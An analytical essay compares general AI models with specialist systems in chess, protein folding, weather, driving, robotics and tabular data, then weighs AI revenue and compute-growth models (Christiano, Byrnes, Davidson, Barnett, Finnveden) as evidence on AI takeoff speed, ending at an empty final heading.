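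*Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) puts modern Stockfish at about 3700 on a different rating scale. Carlini adapted the engine to run on a mid-1990s desktop computer and estimates that it would still reach 3300 on that hardware, compared with just under 2800 for Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time. General models are also more expensive. A single game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

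Small weaknesses add up over a game. In positions from human games, 11% of Gemini's moves were serious mistakes, meaning they lowered the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. If that rate were the same on every move, Gemini would play 40 moves without a serious mistake in only about 1% of games.

General models have improved quickly at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average Chess.com player, rated 611. In early 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported a large improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. Ratings from different sites aren't interchangeable, but going from around the level of the average online player to 2201 in about a year is a large rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol have successors that may play better. In August 2025, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*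 said that Stockfish would beat every frontier model "without a doubt", and the 2026 ratings give no reason to think this has changed.

Bhaskar and colleagues' model, Queen, combines a small language model with the network from Leela, a specialist chess engine. Queen can explain its moves and is rated 2697, close to the median grandmaster. But the Leela network is rated 2987 by itself, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), so playing through the language model lowers its rating by about 290 points. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written description of the board at an early stage of training, the model lost every game.

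### Protein structure

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four general models to write out the structures of 180 proteins without tools. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models had to give the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. The scores below compare the predicted shape with the real one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score above about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right.

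| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins | Structures released in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold, a specialist | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

On each set of proteins, the best general model closes only 8% to 14% of the gap between a random chain and ESMFold. OpenDDE, a stronger specialist that can also model proteins together with other molecules, as AlphaFold 3 does, scored between 0.872 and 0.958 on the full versions of the three sets, though it had the advantage of looking up the sequences of related proteins.

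Writing thousands of coordinates as text is an awkward way to show what a model knows about a protein. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, asked easier questions about 12 proteins with no close relatives among structures released before June 2026. One task was to name pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 37% of its pairs, Gemini 4 Neon for 28% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 19%, compared with 2% by chance. These results show that general models know something about protein structure, but not how far they are behind AlphaFold, which Mungall and Joachimiak did not run on these proteins.

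General models can also detect when a small change to a protein matters. In another test, Mungall and Joachimiak changed single amino acids in 38 enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 versions as active when the change was at a site the reaction needs, and all 58 when the same kind of change was elsewhere. But the models gave wrong answers as confidently as correct ones.

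Liu and colleagues also built Calpha, which combines a general model with two specialist ones. The general model, Qwen3.5-9B, takes in a protein's sequence along with information from a specialist protein model. A second specialist model then turns Qwen's internal state into a structure. Calpha scored 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 on the full versions of the three sets. Connecting the two specialist models without Qwen gave 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917, although the training also differed. Adding Qwen therefore made folding available in a chat but did not make it more accurate. The protein training also reduced Qwen's score on general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, a case of negative transfer.

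Specialist systems still lead in CASP, the biennial contest in protein structure prediction. EnsembleFold, which runs several specialist prediction programs and chooses among their answers, took several first places in 2026, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). It was developed by Nankai University and a supercomputing centre in Tianjin. Google DeepMind has broken up its AlphaFold team, but Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, explains that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and that researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. One result is ESMFold2, which Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, credit with a huge new atlas of predicted structures.

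### Weather

In weather forecasting, specialist AI models compete mainly with older programs that simulate the physics of the atmosphere. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that no agent built on a language model matches the specialist AI models in numerical prediction.

Specialist systems have done especially well on hurricanes. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model that year. It had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first forecast a path towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida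 Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) finds that specialist AI models now also forecast record-breaking heat better than physics-based models do. The AI models used to be suspect on extreme weather because they learn from the past. According to the paper, some of their scores are probably too favourable because of the data used to check the forecasts.

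General language models are more useful for explaining a forecast than for making one. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write the forecast discussions that US government forecasters publish. The model takes its numbers from WeatherNext 2, a DeepMind weather model. Training by trial and error raised its score for faithfulness to those numbers from 0.881 to 0.940. *WeatherSyn* (2026) found that a model trained to write weather reports beat general ones, with an average precision of 0.60 against about 0.5. The general models tested were as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this is weak evidence about how the two kinds of model compare in late 2026.

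### Driving, robots and tables

Testing general and specialist systems against each other on public roads would be dangerous, so the best evidence about driving is what companies put in their cars. Waymo's research model EMMA, from 2024, was a version of Gemini that took in camera images and wrote its planned route as text. It did well on standard planning tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time, did not use laser or radar measurements, and needed a lot of computing power. In late 2025, Waymo described a system for its cars that combines a fast network for sensor data with a slower model, fine-tuned from Gemini, for unusual situations. Waymo distils its large models into smaller ones that can run in the car. The result is a specialist system that gets part of its ability from a general model.

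Robot control has moved in a similar direction. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project combined data from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data, a model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratories' own methods. For robots that already had plenty of data, the combined data did not help a model of the same size, but a much larger model built from a general vision and language model did better. This fits the courier example, in which data from elsewhere helped most when local data were scarce.

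The standard method for tables of data, such as hospital records or lists of loans, has long been to train a separate set of decision trees for each table. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is trained once on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the strongest earlier methods in 2.8 seconds, even when they had four hours of tuning. TabPFN is still a specialist because it works only with tables. General language models can also process tables if each row is written as a sentence, but in an early test of this approach, TabLLM, it was competitive mainly when there were very few training examples.

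In both robotics and tabular data, a broad specialist system has beaten narrower ones. This is evidence that breadth helps within a field, but not that a chatbot would beat either kind of specialist.

### What these fields have in common

Five explanations for the specialists' lead come up often. This table is a rough judgement of where each applies:

| Field | Data unlike text or ordinary images | Plentiful data or a perfect simulator | Strict time limits | Very low error rates | Rewards search |
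|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protein structure | Output only | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Driving | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot control | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Tables | Partly | Varies | No | No | No |

One explanation for the lead of specialist systems is that they work with data unfamiliar to general models. This explanation works best for weather. GraphCast, a DeepMind model from 2023, describes the atmosphere at one moment with about 235 million numbers, far too many for a language model to write out. The explanation works less well for chess and proteins, because a chess position fits in a line of text and a protein sequence is a string of letters. Unfamiliar data are also not always a lasting obstacle, since general models adapted with local data did well on medical images.

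The three clear cases of specialist systems remaining ahead are chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, and all three have plentiful task data. A chess program can generate unlimited games by playing itself, and biologists and meteorologists have built up huge public records over decades. But programming also has plentiful data, as well as automatic tests, and general models overtook the specialists there. This may be because AI companies train their general models heavily on programming and have less reason to train them on protein coordinates or weather maps.

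Two results suggest that general models may lack the relevant training more than the ability to learn. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama language model trained on chess data reached an estimated rating of 2630, compared with about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a small folding network scored 0.346 with the bare protein sequence and 0.347 with information from a Qwen model that had no protein training. It scored 0.712 with a protein-trained Qwen that also received information from the specialist protein model. If general models do lack mainly the training, some of these leads could disappear quickly once an AI company included the data, although the company might not bother if its model can run the specialist as a tool.

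**Time limits.** A car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres a second, so it can't wait for a large model to reason at length. Time limits can favour a small model, but that model need not be trained only on driving or robot data. Google's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, divides the work between a model on a remote server and a small network on the robot. The system takes about a quarter of a second to respond to what it sees, but sends movement commands to the robot 50 times a second. Time limits don't explain why specialist systems remain ahead in chess, where the language models reasoned at length and still lost.

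**Low error rates** matter most in driving. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a driverless system would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly. A company with a large fleet can collect that evidence, along with examples of rare dangers. A high safety standard holds back specialist and general systems alike, but it favours the developer with the better record, which at the moment is more likely to be a company that concentrates on driving.

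Much of Stockfish's strength comes from searching through many possibilities. Its rating rises by 860 points when the limit on how many positions it can search goes from 10 to 3,000, and Gemini is ahead of it at the lower limit. But Leela's network is rated 2987 without any search, so a specialist can also win through training alone. The quality of the search matters too. Carlini attributes 720 of the 1,335 points that chess engines have gained since 1996 to better programming, and the rest to faster hardware.

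Search helps less when a program can't tell which answer is best. Calpha's average score on the CASP16 proteins was 0.635 with one attempt per protein. Choosing the best of 16 attempts would have raised it to 0.679, but that would have required already knowing the real structures. Choosing the attempt most similar to the others gave 0.642. Chess programs don't have this problem to the same degree, because the rules determine who has won.

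Specialist systems remain ahead for different reasons in different fields. The most common reason is a large supply of task data that general models have not fully used, and this explanation fits chess, proteins and weather best. Search adds to the lead in chess. Cars and robots still use specialised models because of time limits and safety requirements, even when those models are derived from general ones.

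### How uneven general models are

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives the most detailed profile of this unevenness. Its ten domains are worth up to 10 points each:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
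| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 23 of those points came from four domains: reasoning, mathematics, hearing, and reading and writing. Its scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. The tests cover human abilities, so they don't directly measure skills such as predicting protein structures.

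The research organisation METR measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the system succeeds at in about half of attempts. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several domains. They were around an hour or more on many reasoning and programming tests, but only about two minutes on tests of using a computer through its screen. Most horizons were doubling every few months, while that of Tesla's driving system, a specialist, took more than a year to double. These figures are old by the standards of the field, and METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of the tasks, but small errors in those estimates could not explain a difference of 30 times or more between domains.

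The gap between general and specialist systems has closed fastest in protein annotation. Protein domains are sections of a protein with a recognisable structure or function. In Mungall and Joachimiak's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly named at least one domain family for 7 of 45 proteins, Opus 5.5 for 35 and Fable 5.2 for 39. They also cite Tu and Chen's finding that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 predict the next amino acid in a sequence about as well as dedicated protein models. In another test they cite, the best general model ranked altered versions of proteins better than most specialist models that use only the sequence, but worse than the leading specialist model.

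General models have also improved at chess, but they remain far behind Stockfish, which keeps getting better. Specialist systems lead in numerical weather forecasting, and general models are mostly used for other weather work, such as interpreting warnings and writing reports.

General models have progressed least at writing out protein structures. Liu and colleagues tested each model once, so their results can't show a trend, but the models scored so close to a random chain that earlier ones can't have been much worse. A forecaster can extend the rise in general models' chess ratings to guess when they might overtake specialist systems, but scores for protein coordinates have hardly risen, so a forecast there has to depend on whether AI companies choose to train for the task.

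## Revenue from general AI as evidence on takeoff speed

Test scores show where general systems have overtaken specialist ones, but they don't measure how much the change is worth. Revenue covers every task that people pay to use a general system for. In 2023, Paul Christiano proposed using revenue to test views about takeoff speed.

### Christiano's test

Christiano observed that most people in AI safety expect growth to become explosively fast eventually, but they disagree about how much impact AI will have before it can double world output every year. World output is a poor early test because AI hardly affects it until late on either view. AI revenue should start to rise much sooner.

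On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, and on the fast view they will earn less. Christiano didn't know how much less, so he used a range from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. The low end represents something like ten people in a basement, and the high end is just short of the slow view. He spread the probability evenly over these six orders of magnitude (a log-uniform distribution), so explosive growth on the fast view is as likely to begin with revenue between $10 million and $100 million as with revenue between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

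If revenue reaches *R* dollars a year and growth is still ordinary, the fast view gave this outcome a probability of (13 − log₁₀*R*)/6. The slow view gave it a probability of about 1. The evidence therefore favours slow takeoff by a factor of

6 / (13 − log₁₀*R*).

When revenue reaches $1 billion, it has grown through two of the six orders of magnitude, so the odds of slow takeoff are multiplied by 3/2. The factor is 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion. Someone who started with even odds would give slow takeoff a 60% chance at $1 billion, 75% at $100 billion and 86% at $1 trillion. Someone who started 90% confident in fast takeoff would still give fast takeoff a 75% chance at $100 billion.

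Christiano accepts that rising revenue can only count against the fast view, though this may seem unfair. In his example, Alice thinks the world will end at a particular time, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment before then. Each day that passes makes Bob's view less likely. The slow view can also fail, but only all at once. If explosive growth began tomorrow, revenue would be far too low for the slow view to be right.

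The test is weaker at separating slow takeoff from a future in which AI never causes explosive growth. If someone starts with a one-third probability each for slow takeoff, fast takeoff and "never", and thinks revenue is as likely to pass $100 billion under "never" as under slow takeoff, then once revenue passes $100 billion, slow takeoff and "never" each rise to 43% and fast takeoff falls to 14%.

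### Where revenue stands in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), and $17 billion in the third quarter alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These figures come from the securities filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI is still private, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. The second-quarter figure was up 18% from the first quarter, which implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion. Together, the two companies had revenue of about $56 billion in nine months.

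News reports often give a larger number, the annualised run rate, which scales revenue from a short period, sometimes a single day, up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

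The two companies also count sales differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September, several outlets put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion because the company had given investors a figure calculated more like Anthropic's.

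Adding the cloud providers' AI revenue to Anthropic's would count the providers' cut twice. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. If those proportions still hold, removing the cut lowers Anthropic's revenue by about 7.5%.

Here is what Christiano's test gives for several ways of adding up the two companies' revenue, in billions of dollars:

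| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total | Chance of slow takeoff, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2026, if the fourth quarter only matches the third | 50 | 32 | 83 | 74% |
| Third quarter, multiplied by four | 68 | 40 | 108 | 75% |
| Latest run rates | 81 | 50 | 131 | 76% |
| Run rates, with OpenAI's September figure on roughly Anthropic's method | 81 | 70 | 151 | 77% |

The accounting hardly affects the test, which works in orders of magnitude. The total also leaves out Google, the Chinese developers and other sellers of general models. Including them would change little, because revenue would have to reach about $320 billion to raise the chance of slow takeoff to 80%.

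Christiano guessed in 2023 that general AI would earn around $1 billion that year and $10 billion in another two or three years, if not sooner. He also thought the technology of the time could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress. If his guess for 2023 was about right, revenue has since grown roughly a hundredfold, faster than he forecast.

This growth is also hard to reconcile with the claim that almost every real task requires full general intelligence. If that claim were true, partly general systems should have earned very little.

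Revenue still has to grow almost another hundredfold to reach $10 trillion. The two companies' combined revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in about three years. But Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 144% in the previous quarter, and OpenAI's run rate has since stopped rising. Anyone who expects explosive growth before 2029 should therefore probably expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard, because revenue may not have enough time to become large first.

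### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who expects a future brain-like method to become superintelligent, disputed the test in an online exchange with Christiano. He thinks that no early version of the AI that matters exists yet, and that revenue from language models is therefore evidence about the market for a useful kind of software. The size of that market doesn't follow from his belief in fast takeoff, just as the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, doesn't follow from the law of conservation of energy. A physicist who believes in the law can still predict the half-life, but only by using other knowledge. Byrnes objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for him by treating his lack of one as a log-uniform distribution.

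Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about other AI. If language models transform the world before Byrnes's kind of AI arrives, the takeoff is slow, and Byrnes's kind of AI may not be the one that matters for managing the risks. So a person who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that other AI won't transform the world first. Christiano allowed that Byrnes might expect other AI to fall short only somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in revenue, in which case revenue would provide evidence only once it entered that range.

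Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Byrnes calls a takeoff fast if it reaches the explosive stage less than two years after people widely know how the new algorithms basically work. If language models were earning $20 trillion a year and then someone invented a brain-like method that took off in 18 months, the takeoff would be fast by Byrnes's definition and slow by Christiano's. Revenue can test Christiano's version, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a method that nobody has invented will improve.

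Byrnes also suggested that language models might level off at about the importance of the internet, cars or the printing press. That would be an enormous effect. He guessed that the internet was worth more than $10 trillion to the economy. But language models could have that effect without producing early failures that resemble later, more dangerous ones, or changing what people should do now about the risks of more powerful AI. Byrnes considered those two possibilities the main reasons to care whether takeoff is slow.

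Christiano doubted that the internet adds as much as $10 trillion and asked where Byrnes expected the plateau to be. If it could have been at $10 billion or $100 billion, passing those levels is evidence against a plateau. If it could only be between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, Byrnes needs a reason why AI can have a $1 trillion impact but not a $10 trillion one. Christiano conceded that AI might have to reach about $100 trillion a year to settle the matter strictly, and offered to extend the range to that level. He thought the world would already have changed and prepared a good deal by $10 trillion.

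Byrnes's best argument against the arithmetic is that part of the revenue range was never plausible. He put the translation industry at about $60 billion a year and noted that tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He thought nobody reasonable would have predicted that ordinary AI would stay below $1 billion forever. If so, revenue passing $1 billion should not count against the fast view. If the range started at $60 billion instead, today's revenue of about $108 billion would be almost worthless as evidence, raising the chance of slow takeoff only from 50% to 53%.

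Christiano answered that the uses of language models were not obvious in advance. He had not assumed that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write code well enough to help engineers. This is fair, but it means that the surprise was the models' abilities, and revenue only summarizes them. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by the abilities should change their mind, but thought the dollar figure added little information. At the time, he was mostly surprised that it was so low, since the IT industry was worth more than $1 trillion a year. Revenue does add evidence that customers found the abilities worth paying for.

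### How the starting assumptions change the result

The next table applies the same calculation to different ranges for the fast view. Each entry is the chance of slow takeoff, starting from even odds, if revenue reaches that level without explosive growth.

| Range for the fast view | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 60% | 75% | 86% | 95% |
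| $10 million to $100 trillion | 58% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 50% | 67% | 80% | 93% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 50% | 50% | 50% | 77% |

With the last range, all revenue so far is irrelevant. Nobody can refute that choice with today's revenue, but anyone who makes it must change their mind quickly once revenue passes $1 trillion. A forecaster who wrote down the range in 2018 would also deserve more credit for it than one who chose it after seeing the revenue.

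Another participant in the exchange explained why someone might choose a high, narrow range. If there are weak and strong kinds of thinking, and only the strong kind can cause explosive growth, the important evidence is what language models can and can't do. Surprisingly high revenue would show that weak thinking is worth more than expected, but not that the distinction is wrong. Christiano wanted proponents to name tasks that the weak kind can't do. Without such a list, they can reclassify each new success as weak thinking.

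The same participant thought that about two bits of evidence, a factor of four, was too little to complain about, since a person could update that much and still find fast takeoff more likely. Christiano replied that even a factor of two is significant, because realistic evidence on messy questions usually comes in factors of about that size. Ten such factors are enough to move someone from 99.9% confidence to 50%, so people can't keep ignoring them.

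Revenue growth is weaker evidence for slow takeoff if the fast view is based on time. Yudkowsky might expect early AI to earn more each year until somebody happens to build the powerful kind. If the chance of that is 10% a year, the chance of getting from 2023 to 2026 without it is 73%, which favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1.4. Christiano's distribution gives a factor of 2 over the same three years because it is based on orders of magnitude of revenue, which have passed quickly, rather than on years.

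### Which revenue belongs to general AI

Christiano applied the test to "general and giant deep learning systems". Revenue from ChatGPT clearly belongs in this category, but revenue from a specialised product that contains a general model is much harder to classify.

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for legal software, and the software company pays $40 of that to the developer of the general model inside it. Revenue from general AI could reasonably be counted as the developer's $40 or the customer's $100, but adding the two counts the $40 twice. The $100 probably overstates the model's contribution, because it also pays for legal databases, sales staff and support. But the developer's revenue can include money that no customer paid. When Harvey's direct costs exceeded its revenue, investors were covering the difference.

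Developers' revenue can also understate the use of general AI. When Intercom replaced Claude with its own model, Apex, Anthropic lost the sales, but Intercom's customers still paid for each problem the software resolved. Apex is a specialist under the definitions used here, yet it began as a general open-weight model. If many companies do the same, developers' revenue could level off even as the use of models derived from general ones keeps growing. Revenue can also be overcounted. Waymo's driving system gets part of its ability from Gemini, but taxi fares also pay for the cars, so counting every fare as general AI revenue would overstate the language model's contribution.

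Advertising revenue is also hard to interpret. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly". Advertisers pay for the attention of ChatGPT's users, so this revenue depends on a general system being popular, but it doesn't measure what the system's work is worth.

### Revenue, value and cost

Revenue usually understates value. If a case used to cost $50 to handle and a general system handles it equally well for $1, the system's developer earns $1 and the customer saves $49. Competition can widen this gap between revenue and value. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, although greater use more than made up for it. Customers who got the same work for less were better off, but the test would have recorded a smaller impact. A forecaster could use value instead, but would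 then have to restate the fast view's range in terms of value too.

A developer that uses its own model for research earns no revenue from that work, though it would if it sold the same work to another company. Christiano therefore suggested that cost might be a more robust measure than revenue, particularly if large technology companies reinvest most of what AI produces.

The two measures are currently close. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. Dina gives OpenAI's adjusted operating loss as $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion, not counting whatever the adjustment leaves out. Together, the two companies' costs come to about $154 billion a year, which raises the probability of slow takeoff from 50% to 77%.

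Cost could become a misleading measure as spending grows, because it includes spending to serve customers who may never come. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030. If it spends that money and demand is weaker than expected, the cost measure will rise by hundreds of billions of dollars even though AI has had less impact than investors hoped.

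## What overtaking implies for when AI's effects arrive

Revenue shows how much people already pay for general AI, but not how quickly AI will take over the rest of their work. That speed depends on whether specialist or general systems do most of the automating, and on whether AI takes over tasks one at a time or together.

### Three patterns

In the specialist-led pattern, companies build a separate system for each task, starting with the most profitable, and automation takes decades. In the early-general pattern, general systems overtake specialists in some fields while still weak in others, and their use spreads gradually. In the late-general pattern, general systems remain second best almost everywhere, then overtake most specialists and most people within a few years.

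| | Specialist-led | Early-general | Late-general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Occupations shrink one at a time while others keep hiring | Many occupations lose some of their tasks, but few disappear quickly | Little change at first, then many occupations shrink together |
| World output | Growth stays near today's 2.8% a year, or a little above it | Growth rises over several years, so output may double in four years before it doubles in one | Ordinary growth until shortly before a very rapid rise |
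| Warning time | Decades, field by field | Years, with rising revenue and visible failures | Months or a few years, with more signs in test results than in everyday life |

The effect on jobs depends heavily on how fast AI automates work. Suppose 100 million people do work that AI will eventually take over. If specialist systems automate 1% of that work a year, a million people a year will need other work. If general systems automate 60% of it in three years, the number rises to 20 million a year. Retraining programmes might cope with a million people a year, but probably not with 20 million.

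General AI models can lead in some parts of an economy while specialist systems lead in others. General models overtook dedicated translation systems years ago, but specialist systems still lead in weather forecasting. A forecast of total output depends mainly on which kind of system leads in most of the work.

### Davidson's model

In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, modelled how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2022. The AI at either stage could be one general system or many systems working together, so the model doesn't assume that general systems overtake specialist ones. The percentages count tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them.

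Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 100% of tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to nine plausible. The comparison with chimpanzees suggests a small gap, because human brains are only about three times as large as theirs and training a model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computation. But AI's abilities are uneven, which suggests the gap could be large. Davidson expected language models to master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less computation than others, and tasks across the economy vary more than benchmarks do.

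In the threshold model, a gap of four orders of magnitude corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders, if we count 99% of tasks as all of them. That is a wide spread, although Davidson's thresholds compare AI with people, not with specialist systems.

The model then adds feedback. As AI becomes more useful, investors spend more on chips and research. AI also does part of the research, which improves algorithms and chips and so lets AI do even more of the research. Davidson expected AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. In his simulations, automating research cuts the time AI takes to get from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

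His central estimate for that transition is three years, which requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year. Without automated research, it would take about seven and a half years.

Davidson estimated a 10% chance that takeoff would last under three months, 25% under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten, but said these numbers were not robust. They depend partly on how hard it is to build AI that can do everything. If this took 100,000 times less computation than he assumed, he would raise the chance of a takeoff lasting under three years from 50% to 70%.

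Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the 20% point should come earlier there. He gave about a 30% chance of getting from 20% to 100% in under three years when counting only AI research tasks.

### Barnett's range in years

Matthew Barnett guessed in 2023 that AI that can automate almost everything would need five to ten orders of magnitude more training compute than AI that can automate a few valuable tasks. The table converts Barnett's range and Davidson's gap into years. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the transition, and possibly a hundredfold.

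| Growth in computation | Davidson's gap (4 orders) | Barnett's low end (5 orders) | Barnett's high end (10 orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year | 8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5-fold a year | 5.7 years | 7.2 years | 14.3 years |
| 22-fold a year | 3 years | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 100-fold a year | 2 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |

The columns measure slightly different things. Barnett starts from a few tasks instead of 20% of them. He also counts training computation without the gain from better algorithms, and including that gain would shorten his times. If GPT-4 marks the bottom of his range, fivefold growth from 2023 reaches the top between 2030 and 2037.

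Barnett said that a range of five orders of magnitude of computation would lead him to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. A slow takeoff needs time for a four-year doubling of output, so AI must take at least four years to go from automating a few tasks to automating nearly everything. AI would cross five orders of magnitude in less than four years only if computation grew more than about 18-fold a year. At fivefold growth, it would take about seven years, which is long enough for a slow takeoff. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on rapid growth in computation as well as a narrow range.

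### Finnveden's argument from numbers

The late-general pattern requires weak general AI to be of little use. Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. Training a large model takes so much computation that the same chips can then run a very large number of copies.

Suppose a model has *p* parameters and needs *k* × *p* operations to process a token. Developers train it on *m* tokens for each parameter, and a token costs about three times as much to process in training as in use. Training therefore takes 3*kmp*² operations. If it lasts *N* seconds, the chips that trained the model can later run it at this many tokens a second:

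3*mp* / *N*

The number of tokens rises with *p*, so developers of larger models can run more copies, because the compute needed to train a model grows with the square of its size, while the compute needed to run it grows only in proportion to its size.

Finnveden applied this to the world's AI chips in 2023. With *m* at 20, a standard ratio at the time, a quarter of those chips could train a model with about 11 trillion parameters in a year. They could then run it at about 23 million tokens a second, enough for nearly half a million copies at 50 tokens a second each.

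If 100,000 people do AI research, the model produces 230 tokens per researcher for every second they all spend thinking. If each token were worth a second of a researcher's time, AI would already be doing 230 times as much research as people. It would have matched their total output much earlier, when a token was worth about 1/230 of a researcher's second. Finnveden concludes that AI will change the world through large amounts of mediocre or specialised thinking before it is broadly better than human experts. It could reason at great length, divide work into small pieces, or produce many solutions and pick the best. A later reader mentioned a leading coding system that used a median of 2.6 million tokens for each software fix.

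The argument assumes that quantity can make up for quality. Finnveden acknowledges that if it can't, people might go on doing most AI research until AI finally "gets it" and takes over by a huge margin, which is the late-general pattern. In chess, for example, half a million weak players voting on each move would still lose to Stockfish. Quantity helps most where there is a way to recognise a good answer, such as a proof checker.

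Finnveden also allows that AI might automate one task at a time, and that using it for tasks it does worse than people might never matter much. If so, the half a million copies would all work on the tasks that AI does well, and the order in which AI masters tasks would matter more than the number of copies.

### The pace in late 2026

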